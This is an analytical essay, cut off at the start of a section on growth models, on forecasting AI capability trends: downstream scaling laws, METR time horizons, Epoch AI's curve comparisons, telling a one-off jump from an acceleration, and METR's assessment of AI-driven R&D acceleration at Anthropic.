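Scaling laws would be more useful to forecasters if they worked for scores on tasks as well as for loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores stayed flat before rising sharply, got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy, or showed no trend. The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. For example, scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one set of models but followed a clean scaling law in another.

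Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They trained models in 130 experiments at Apple and fitted one law to 12 benchmarks:

−ln Q = A / C^α,

where Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and A and α differ between benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues chose this form because it fitted and don't offer an explanation for it. But it is the form that all-or-nothing scoring would produce if the error per step fell as a power law, since −ln(p¹⁰) is just ten times the error per step.

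The law predicted accuracy for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as those used to fit it. Its predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Predicting a model's loss and then converting it to accuracy gave errors about three times as large.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe and the mix of text fixed, and fitted the law only to models that already scored at least 5 points above chance. They therefore showed that an ability often improves predictably once it has appeared, but predicting when it will appear is much harder. When they trained models on general web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. A 6.7-fold increase in training computation is also fairly small, since developers who quadrupled their computation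 every year would reach it in less than a year and a half.

More flexible methods can predict task performance more accurately. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network, trained on the records of earlier models, that predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard logistic law. Combining many questions also makes performance easier to predict. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, although some single problems didn't follow the trend. A broad index such as the ECI should therefore be more predictable from scale than any one ability, but it gives correspondingly little information about when a particular ability will arrive.

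### From computation to calendar time

Everything so far concerns what happens as computation increases. A forecaster wants to know what happens as the years pass, and the link between the two is how fast developers increase effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computation. If ability depends on the logarithm of effective compute,

change in ability per year = change in ability per tenfold increase × tenfold increases per year.

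If success on the ten-step task rises from 11% to 60% when effective compute grows 19-fold, the rise takes 2.7 years when compute triples every year and 15 months when it grows tenfold every year. If a developer makes the whole 19-fold increase between one model and the next, users see the whole rise at once, even though the relation between compute and ability hasn't changed. An ability with a sharp threshold, however, will appear suddenly in calendar time even if effective compute grows steadily.

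Better methods complicate this because they can change the scaling law. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a training method that gives loss a steeper scaling exponent. The fitted law correctly predicted a run that used eight times as much computation as any in the fit, and the method's advantage grew with scale. Suppose a new method raises the exponent from 0.15 to 0.17 and at first performs as well as the old one. After a hundredfold increase in computation, the old method would need 1.8 times as much computation to match the new one, and after a ten-thousandfold increase it would need 3.4 times as much. A small experiment would therefore underestimate how much the new method will speed up progress at larger scales.

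Developers can also improve a model after this initial training, for example by teaching it to follow instructions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this can substantially raise the model's scores without changing the computation used for the initial training. The gain is a vertical jump when scores are plotted against that computation, but it may look smooth or abrupt when they are plotted against time, depending on how quickly developers find and adopt the technique.

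Within a single training run, computation and calendar time advance together, so an ability that appears abruptly as computation increases also appears abruptly in time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, warns that tests of a partly trained model therefore offer limited assurance about the finished one. Baherwani and colleagues saw abilities appear between saved versions of a model separated by less than 1% of its training. In a three-month training run, that would be about fifteen hours.

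## What curve has measured AI progress followed?

Forecasters rely on records of released models to see how capability changes over time, and the best known is METR's chart of time horizons. When METR published the chart in March 2025, the horizons of the best models since 2019 lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, doubling about every seven months. METR also tried a straight line in plain minutes and a hyperbola, but the exponential fitted much better. METR's method does not force the chart into any particular shape because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, it uses release dates only to plot the horizons, not to estimate them.

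### From seven months to under four

In January 2026 METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The first five rows of this table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the last comes from its November update. The right-hand column shows each doubling time as growth per year.

| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
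| Old | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| New | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Old | since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| New | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

A pure exponential has the same doubling time whichever year the fit begins. On the old tasks, METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 196 days to 109 as the starting year moved from 2019 to 2024, which suggests that growth has been faster than exponential. However, the later fits use fewer models, and METR gives no confidence intervals for the fits that start in 2024.

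The choice of tasks also affects the slope. With METR's new tasks, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, though it is a 26% increase in doublings per year. The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%.

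The change may be more than noise, even though the new doubling time falls just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and 102 of the 228 tasks had not changed. METR thinks that the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore a slightly different trend. When ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, so the choice of tasks seems to matter more than how accurately METR times them.

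By then METR had few tasks left that were hard enough for Claude Opus 4.6 to fail sometimes, so its estimate of the model's 50% horizon was imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that estimate as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of the interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is over a year of progress at one doubling every four months. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally.

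In May 2026, METR announced that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Once horizons passed that limit, the chart could show that models were still improving, but not how fast.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The resulting doubling time, about 3.6 months, is shorter than the January estimate for models since 2023 but longer than the one for models since 2024. It confirms that growth is now much faster than the original seven-month trend, but it isn't evidence that growth sped up further during 2026.

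### Eight candidate curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves on four measures. Two of the measures were the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two with the same kind of statistical model as the ECI, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

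The study uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so if that measure accelerates, the time horizon in minutes is growing faster than exponentially. In the formulas below, y is the measure and t is the number of years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant for each kind of model |
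| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
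| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI tested each curve on data not used to fit it. For the ECI, the analysts fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict the scores of all later models. They then added the later observations one at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again after each. They decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months. To check how robust each ranking was, they dropped one observation at a time, or a block of days, and looked at whether another curve would have ranked first.

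They also prepared the data in four ways. One version used only models that set a record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave each day a value, either by carrying the last record forward or by drawing a line from one record to the next. Interpolating between records matters because companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress even when it isn't. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

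The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, three of the four measures, had sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Across those three, the fit that separated reasoning models from non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Their doubling time on METR's time horizon was therefore between a third and a half of that for non-reasoning models. If this description is right, the time horizon has followed two successive exponentials, and its doubling time need not keep shrinking.

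"Reasoning" is shorthand here for several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers began to use more computation when running models, train them more heavily by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful answers), and have them write out their reasoning. The study can't separate the effects of these changes.

Hindsight may also have influenced its choice of curves. Testing on unseen data penalises a curve that fits noise, but the analysts chose the eight curves in 2026, when they already knew about reasoning models. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to fit a second line and no data to estimate its slope. The reasoning split therefore describes what happened well, but its success doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the change.

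### Close together now, far apart in two years

On each of the three measures, several other curves that bend upwards did about as well as the reasoning split, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate. A made-up example shows why. Suppose an index gains 12 points in 18 months and 24 in the next 18, close to the change of pace that Epoch AI had earlier found in the ECI. Four of the candidate shapes can pass exactly through the index's start, middle and end points.

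| Curve | Formula | Six months later | Two years later | Time horizon two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines | 8 points a year, then 16 | 44 | 68 | 420 hours |
| Quadratic | 4t + 2.67t² | 47 | 87 | 5,600 hours |
| Exponential | 12(2^(t/1.5) − 1) | 48 | 109 | 120,000 hours |
| Hyperbolic | 216/(6 − t) − 36 | 50 | 180 | 2.3 billion hours |

All four curves are at 36 at the end of the data. Over the three years of data, they are never more than 2.4 points apart, which is about as far as individual ECI records are from their trend line. No statistical test could reliably tell the curves apart using a few dozen noisy points.

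Six months after the data end, the highest and lowest curves are about 6 points apart, and the quadratic and the exponential are still within 2 points of each other. After two years, the highest and lowest are 112 points apart. The last column converts this into time horizons, assuming that the best model has a horizon of five hours at the end of the record and that every 5 points double it. Two straight lines give a horizon of about ten working weeks, the quadratic gives nearly three working years, and the exponential gives longer than a career. The hyperbola gives over a million working years and reaches infinity a year later.

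A test that ranks curves by their errors over six months therefore provides little evidence about which one to trust over two years. It may even favour straight lines because they are harder to get badly wrong, whether or not the true trend is straight. To extend a bending curve, a forecaster has to estimate how sharply it bends, and a small error in that estimate grows quickly.

New data will rule out the extreme curves first. The thirteen reasoning models that set ECI records up to June 2026 lay close to one straight line, as the reasoning split predicts, which fits poorly with a hyperbola about to rise steeply. But scatter in the data could hide a gentle bend, like that of the log-augmented line, for years.

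### The case for a ceiling

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fits a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, to the same METR record, using the horizons of 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The fit puts the inflection point, where growth in minutes stops speeding up and starts slowing down, at 6 June 2025. The paper argues that a plateau is about as plausible as continued exponential growth, and that forecasts based on the exponential are fragile.

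The fitted curve misses the horizons by about 5 minutes on average (the root mean square error), compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the logistic curve, which was fitted to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR's was fitted to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. If one curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 15 minutes instead of 5, and another gives GPT-5 a horizon of 128 minutes instead of 138, both are wrong by 10 minutes, but the first estimate is three times the actual value and the second is only 7% too low. Measuring errors in minutes therefore makes the fit depend almost entirely on the last few models.

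Later results have ruled out this curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On the old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August, so a curve with its inflection point between them in June must level off between 3.1 and 4.6 hours. In December 2025, METR published a horizon of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks, though with a wide confidence interval. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours on the new tasks, which account for some of the increase. But even if the new tasks raised the ceiling by 55%, as much as they raised GPT-5's horizon, it would be only about 7 hours.

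The paper's other model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies language-model progress by reasoning progress and represents each with a logistic curve, with inflection points at 21 November 2024 and 6 June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

The paper also proves a theorem about a simplified version, in which capability is the product of k technologies that level off one after another. While all of them are improving, capability grows roughly as e^(kt). When one levels off, growth slows to e^((k−1)t), and it keeps slowing in this way until all of them have leveled off. The doubling time should therefore lengthen in stages, but the doubling time METR measured has shortened. The fitted model avoids this problem because it adds reasoning only from o1 onward, and reasoning can then improve faster than the underlying language model did.

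The statistical support for the fitted model is weak. Its average error is 14 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's single exponential, but it has more parameters, and the paper tests it only on the data used to fit it. A variant with two exponentials has an error of 54 minutes, which the paper takes as a sign that logistic growth is more plausible. Yet that variant includes METR's model as a special case, with the contribution of reasoning set to almost nothing, so it could never do worse than METR's if both were fitted to minimise the error used to score them. It does worse because it was fitted to predict success on individual tasks but scored on errors in minutes. The paper acknowledges that these comparisons are not fair.

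METR replies that the early part of a logistic curve can't show where its ceiling is. Suppose exponential growth alone would have brought the horizon to 5 hours by now. With a ceiling of 500 hours, the true horizon would be 4.95 hours, and with a ceiling of 50 hours, it would be 4.55. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 on the new tasks runs from 2.8 to 12 hours, which is too wide to distinguish these cases. If the underlying exponential doubles every four months, then in two years the horizon would be 320 hours with no ceiling, 195 hours with the 500-hour ceiling and 43 hours with the 50-hour ceiling.

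This is a good reply to anyone who proposes a specific ceiling, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists. METR also reports no sign of slowing. That is relevant evidence, but we wouldn't expect to see slowing yet if the ceiling were distant. The November update still found exponential growth on some tasks, which is only weak evidence so far against a plateau starting in July 2026, because four and a half months is barely longer than one doubling time.

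### Beyond programming and mathematics

In Epoch AI's study, progress sped up on three measures, which mostly test programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hard on both subjects, and both are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check.

WeirdML is an exception because it also tests programming, but a single straight line fitted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent training has not focused on these conditions. If that explains the result, the acceleration may not extend to all programming and may depend on how closely a test resembles what developers train for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of slope.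 *WeirdML Time Horizons* also found that one curve fitted well from June 2023 to February 2026, though it used language models to estimate how long the tasks would take humans, instead of measured times. Both analyses use the same benchmark, so they count as one exception.

METR found similar trends in other kinds of work, but its own tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with precise instructions and automatic scoring. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

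The gap may be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For the same models, 80%-reliability horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026, but the ratios he gives imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

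A constant 33-fold gap would matter less than it seems to, because it equals only about five doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, real work would follow the same curve about 18 months late. The more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, real work is on a flatter curve, and adding a fixed delay to the forecast won't correct it.

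However, four months at one company aren't enough to establish that. The extrapolated horizons also depend on a conversion between ECI points and doublings, and METR didn't measure them directly. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes the conversion as rough and dates it to the index's launch.

Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to these. If 15% of the requests were impossible, an AI would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a typical logistic curve (with β = 0.6), that alone would make the horizon five times shorter. If 20% were impossible, the AI could never exceed 80%. Such tasks might explain part of the gap, but not why it is growing, unless their share was growing too or the AI was getting close to the limit they set.

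The November update also tested judgement directly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved somewhat at designing evaluations. METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but two verbal grades don't give a rate of progress. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, so forecasters have no curve to extend for milestones that require choosing good research directions.

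## How can an acceleration be told apart from a one-off jump?

AI models can exceed an old trend line for three reasons. A developer may have made one unusually large advance, the rate of progress may have risen once and then settled, or the rate may still be rising. These explanations imply very different dates for later milestones but look much the same for the first few months, partly because acceleration is far harder to measure than the rate of progress.

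### Acceleration needs a long record

Suppose an analyst measures capability n times at even intervals over T years, and each measurement has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. For a fitted straight line, the variance of the slope is σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances of the dates from their mean. The average squared distance is about T²/12, so

variance of the rate ≈ 12σ²/(nT²).

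To estimate acceleration, the analyst adds a t² term to the line. Only the part of t² that a straight line can't imitate helps to estimate this term, and the average square of that part is about T⁴/180. The coefficient of t² therefore has a variance of 180σ²/(nT⁴). The acceleration is twice the coefficient, which multiplies the variance by four:

variance of the acceleration ≈ 720σ²/(nT⁴).

Halving the span with the same number of points makes the variance of the estimated rate 4 times as large and that of the estimated acceleration 16 times as large. If the number of points is also halved, the factors are 8 and 32. The table shows the standard errors (the square roots of these variances) for an index with six new models a year and σ = 1.5 points.

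| Span | Models | Standard error of the rate (points a year) | Standard error of the acceleration (points a year, per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 | 2.1 | 16 |
| 2 years | 12 | 0.75 | 2.9 |
| 3 years | 18 | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| 4 years | 24 | 0.27 | 0.5 |

An acceleration of 2 points per year per year would raise the rate from 12 points a year to 16 in two years, which would matter a lot to a forecaster. But after two years of data, the acceleration is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. Detecting it clearly takes about three years, and AI developers may change their methods more often than that.

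Failing to find acceleration in a short record is weak evidence that progress is steady. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* tests METR's time horizons for a change of slope. It concludes that the change is a random fluke if a bent line fits no better than a straight one. That doesn't follow with so few models, because the test could easily miss a real change.

The opposite mistake is to take noise for a bend, which is easy when the analyst picks the date of the break after looking at the data. Epoch AI guarded against this in one of its candidate fits with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises every extra parameter. A bent line adds two parameters, the date of the break and the new slope, so with 13 models it scores better than a straight line only if it cuts the sum of squared errors by about a third.

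Both formulas assume independent errors, which is optimistic. Two versions of the same model tend to share strengths and weaknesses, so they provide less information than two separate models. And if progress is a random walk, as in Farmer and Lafond's model, measuring it more often over the same period barely helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from random changes in progress itself.

### Level shifts and slope changes

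A level shift is a one-off step after which the old rate resumes, while a slope change is a lasting change in the rate. If the old trend was y = a + bt, an analyst can allow for both after a break at time t₀ by writing

y = a + bt + J + k(t − t₀),

where J is the size of the jump and k is the change in the rate. In Epoch AI's comparison of curves, the fit with separate lines for reasoning and other models allowed for both.

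Suppose the old rate is 15 points a year. In each of the three cases below, the index is 6 points above the old line about five months after the break.

| What happened | Lead over the old line after 5 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Time from the break to gain 45 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 6 points | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2.6 years |
| Rate rises from 15 to 30 | 6 | 15 | 30 | 1.5 years |
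| Jump of 3, and rate rises to 22.5 | 6 | 10.5 | 18 | 1.9 years |

On the old trend, the 45 points would have taken three years. The jump makes every later milestone arrive five months earlier, while doubling the rate halves the wait for each one.

After a pure jump, later models stay a fixed distance above the old trend line, whereas after an acceleration they move further and further above it. If the surprising model was a fluke, its successors fall back to the line. Measurements from just after the break also help, because a jump shows up immediately, while a change in slope takes time to become visible.

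Until such data arrive, a larger jump with less acceleration can fit about as well as a smaller jump with more. A line fitted to the new models pivots around the middle of their dates, so if they cover the year after the break, making the slope steeper by 1 point a year lowers the estimated jump by half a point. With only one model after the break, the jump J and the change in slope k can't be separated, because a single data point can't determine two unknowns.

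### Faster progress in 2025

Ryan Greenblatt faced this problem with METR's time horizons in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, August 2025). Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress had sped up somewhat. Developers had also greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4, but neither had produced a very large jump. Greenblatt had thought a horizon of 8 hours was plausible by then, and GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes.

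Greenblatt added that the data were also consistent with a one-off jump when OpenAI released o3 in April, followed by progress closer to the historical average. Between the start of the year and GPT-5's release in early August, the time horizon would double 1.6 times if the doubling time were 135 days and 1.0 times if it were 210 days. A jump of about 50% would account for the difference, and METR's uncertainty about a single model's horizon can be larger than that.

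Later results suggested a lasting acceleration. If the horizon had gone back to doubling every 210 days after o3, it would have reached about 3.3 hours by late November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured 4.8 hours on the same tasks, which implies a doubling about every 140 days. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 is too wide for this result alone to settle the question, but METR's November 2026 estimate of the doubling time is shorter still, at about 3.6 months (110 days). Both doubling times are shorter than the roughly 170 days Greenblatt had expected for the next two years.

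### Eight months of progress in two

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and did not release it to the public. The company tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic's earlier models had followed a straight line on this index, and Mythos Preview was well above that line.

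Anthropic fitted a trend with one break and tried two dates for it. With the break at Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from the second fit, since two months at 4.28 times the old rate equal 8.6 months of earlier progress. The scores read off Anthropic's chart give a smaller figure: Opus 4.6 appears to be at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161, and those 8 points would have taken about six months at the old rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes the mismatch and suggests that its reading of the chart may be off.

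The 4.28 is not a good estimate of the new rate because Mythos Preview was the only model after the later break. The new slope depended entirely on that model's score and on when the analyst assumed the change began. If Opus 4.6 was on the old trend, a jump of about 5 points with no change in the rate would fit equally well.

The simplest explanation for such a jump is a larger model. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large. If Anthropic increased training computation more than usual, it brought future progress forward and couldn't keep up such increases. But *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites Greenblatt's guess that training took around 10²⁷ operations, roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend.

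Anthropic may also have tuned its models to its internal benchmarks. Naam converted the scores to Epoch AI's scale, the ECI, on which Mythos Preview looked less impressive, and Todd presented the two indices as giving different results. A reader pointed out that both charts were based on the same scores from Anthropic, so any inflation from tuning would carry over and the conversion can't reveal it. The conversion does allow a comparison with other companies' models. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so part of the jump may have been catching up.

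The most consequential explanation for the gains would be that AI had begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic interviewed the people who made the advances and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, done without significant help from the weaker models available at the time. It said this evidence was its most direct and the hardest for it to substantiate in public.

In an informal staff poll with 130 responses, the geometric mean estimate was that Mythos Preview made people about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would make overall progress less than twice as fast, because research also needs computation. Todd prefers Greenblatt's estimate that people were 1.6 times as productive, which would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The poll covered work done with Mythos Preview, so it is more relevant to the models that came next than to the jump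 itself.

Todd thought the most plausible explanations for the jump were a fluke, catching up or an unusually large training run, and proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and it matched the earlier trend. This suggests that the jump was specific to one large model, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* concludes that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. But nine days was too short for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to Opus 4.7, so the result could not rule out that a lasting change was just beginning.

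### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR had access to later and better data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, working with Anthropic's internal records, and held about fifteen interviews. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

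Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimates, each comparing progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis | Rate relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
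| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the result. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include in the fit. The range from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9 comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty. This is the problem of scale again, and METR judged that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

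METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The main analysis may have understated the scores of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to public benchmarks less than its competitors do, so the comparison understates its progress. Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 is another reason for doubt, because it raises the ratio of later to earlier progress.

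The overall judgement is based on more than the index. It concerns only well-specified tasks, and most but not all of the team agreed with it. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, it would have been 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and have brought their forecasts forward.

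METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but it is much less sure how much AI contributed. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Brinsa reports that one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's contribution. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which METR treats as very loose evidence. Even a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may have to wait for the computing power to run it, and the experiment may lead nowhere.

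Outsiders can't check most of the case because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who did not see the unredacted report, says that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are also missing. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

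Readers can therefore examine only the index scores, which are weaker evidence than everything METR saw. METR deserves some trust because it had this much access, and especially because it reported results that count against its own conclusion, such as the 1.4. But it also disclosed that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

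Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold, so small differences near it matter. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was only slightly below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

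### Could it be a jump after all?

Mowshowitz says Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that progress jumped at Mythos Preview and otherwise continued at the old rate, though he considers that view valid if only the public models are counted. METR dated each unreleased model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts it on the same timeline as the public models. If only a jump had occurred, the newer models would have stayed a fixed distance above the old trend line. Instead they were further above it, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

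This is a good argument against a jump alone, but it doesn't exclude a jump together with a smaller slope change. dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's chart to test that combination. A line that jumps at Mythos Preview and then rises at 1.63 times the earlier slope matched the points quite well. Developers need time to learn to use a better model and then to train its successor, so dprkay also tried delaying the slope change until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which gave a slope 1.69 times the earlier one.

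dprkay also infers that two of the unreleased models are versions of public ones, because they share dates with them. They differ from the public versions by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. If dprkay is right, the new trend rests on fewer independent models than the chart shows, which makes it harder to separate the jump from the change of slope.

dprkay first took METR's statement about training computation to rule out a jump caused by a larger model, but thinks it might mean only that computation has not been doubling faster than before. In that case, Mythos Preview might have been on the long-run trend for computation while the Opus models released around the same time were below that trend.

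The objection makes the estimated acceleration smaller but doesn't eliminate it. A gain of 45 points would take three years at the old rate of 15 points a year, about 22 months at 1.63 times that rate, and about 19 months at 1.9 times. The difference matters more for Anthropic's threshold than for most forecasts. dprkay thinks the rate has now roughly doubled, but was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026. That would be a continuing acceleration, which is even harder to establish from so few data points than a single change of slope.

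A second critic, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, accepts the slope change but disputes its cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that the ECI's earlier acceleration came mainly from OpenAI, whose models began improving faster around the time reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. On this account, each company's rate roughly doubled once, rather than the whole industry's rate doubling twice. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, about a year later.

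This explanation doesn't require AI systems to have sped up research, and it fits the public scores well. If other developers' acceleration had already happened, it also explains why METR's estimate is lower when they are included. But METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. People without access to those data can't judge how strongly they support that conclusion.

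OpenAI has since published figures that fit less well with a late benefit from reasoning training. They give the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code, measured before any reasoning training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Reinforcement learning applied after the loss was measured can't directly explain the faster fall. However, the faster trend covers only a few months, and one unusually large model could steepen it about as much as a lasting change would.

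If Anthropic's acceleration came simply from adopting a better training method, the company's index should keep rising at about 29 points a year. If AI is speeding up the research, and better models speed it up further, that rate should keep increasing. With six models a year and errors of 1.5 points, an analyst comparing one year with the next could detect an increase from 29 to about 35 points a year, but not a much smaller one.

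## What do growth models predict once AI does research?

If AI speeds up AI research, each better model should speed it up further. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one may take more work than the last. Growth models work out which effect wins. Most of them start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas:

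growth rate of A = θ · L^λ · A^(−β).

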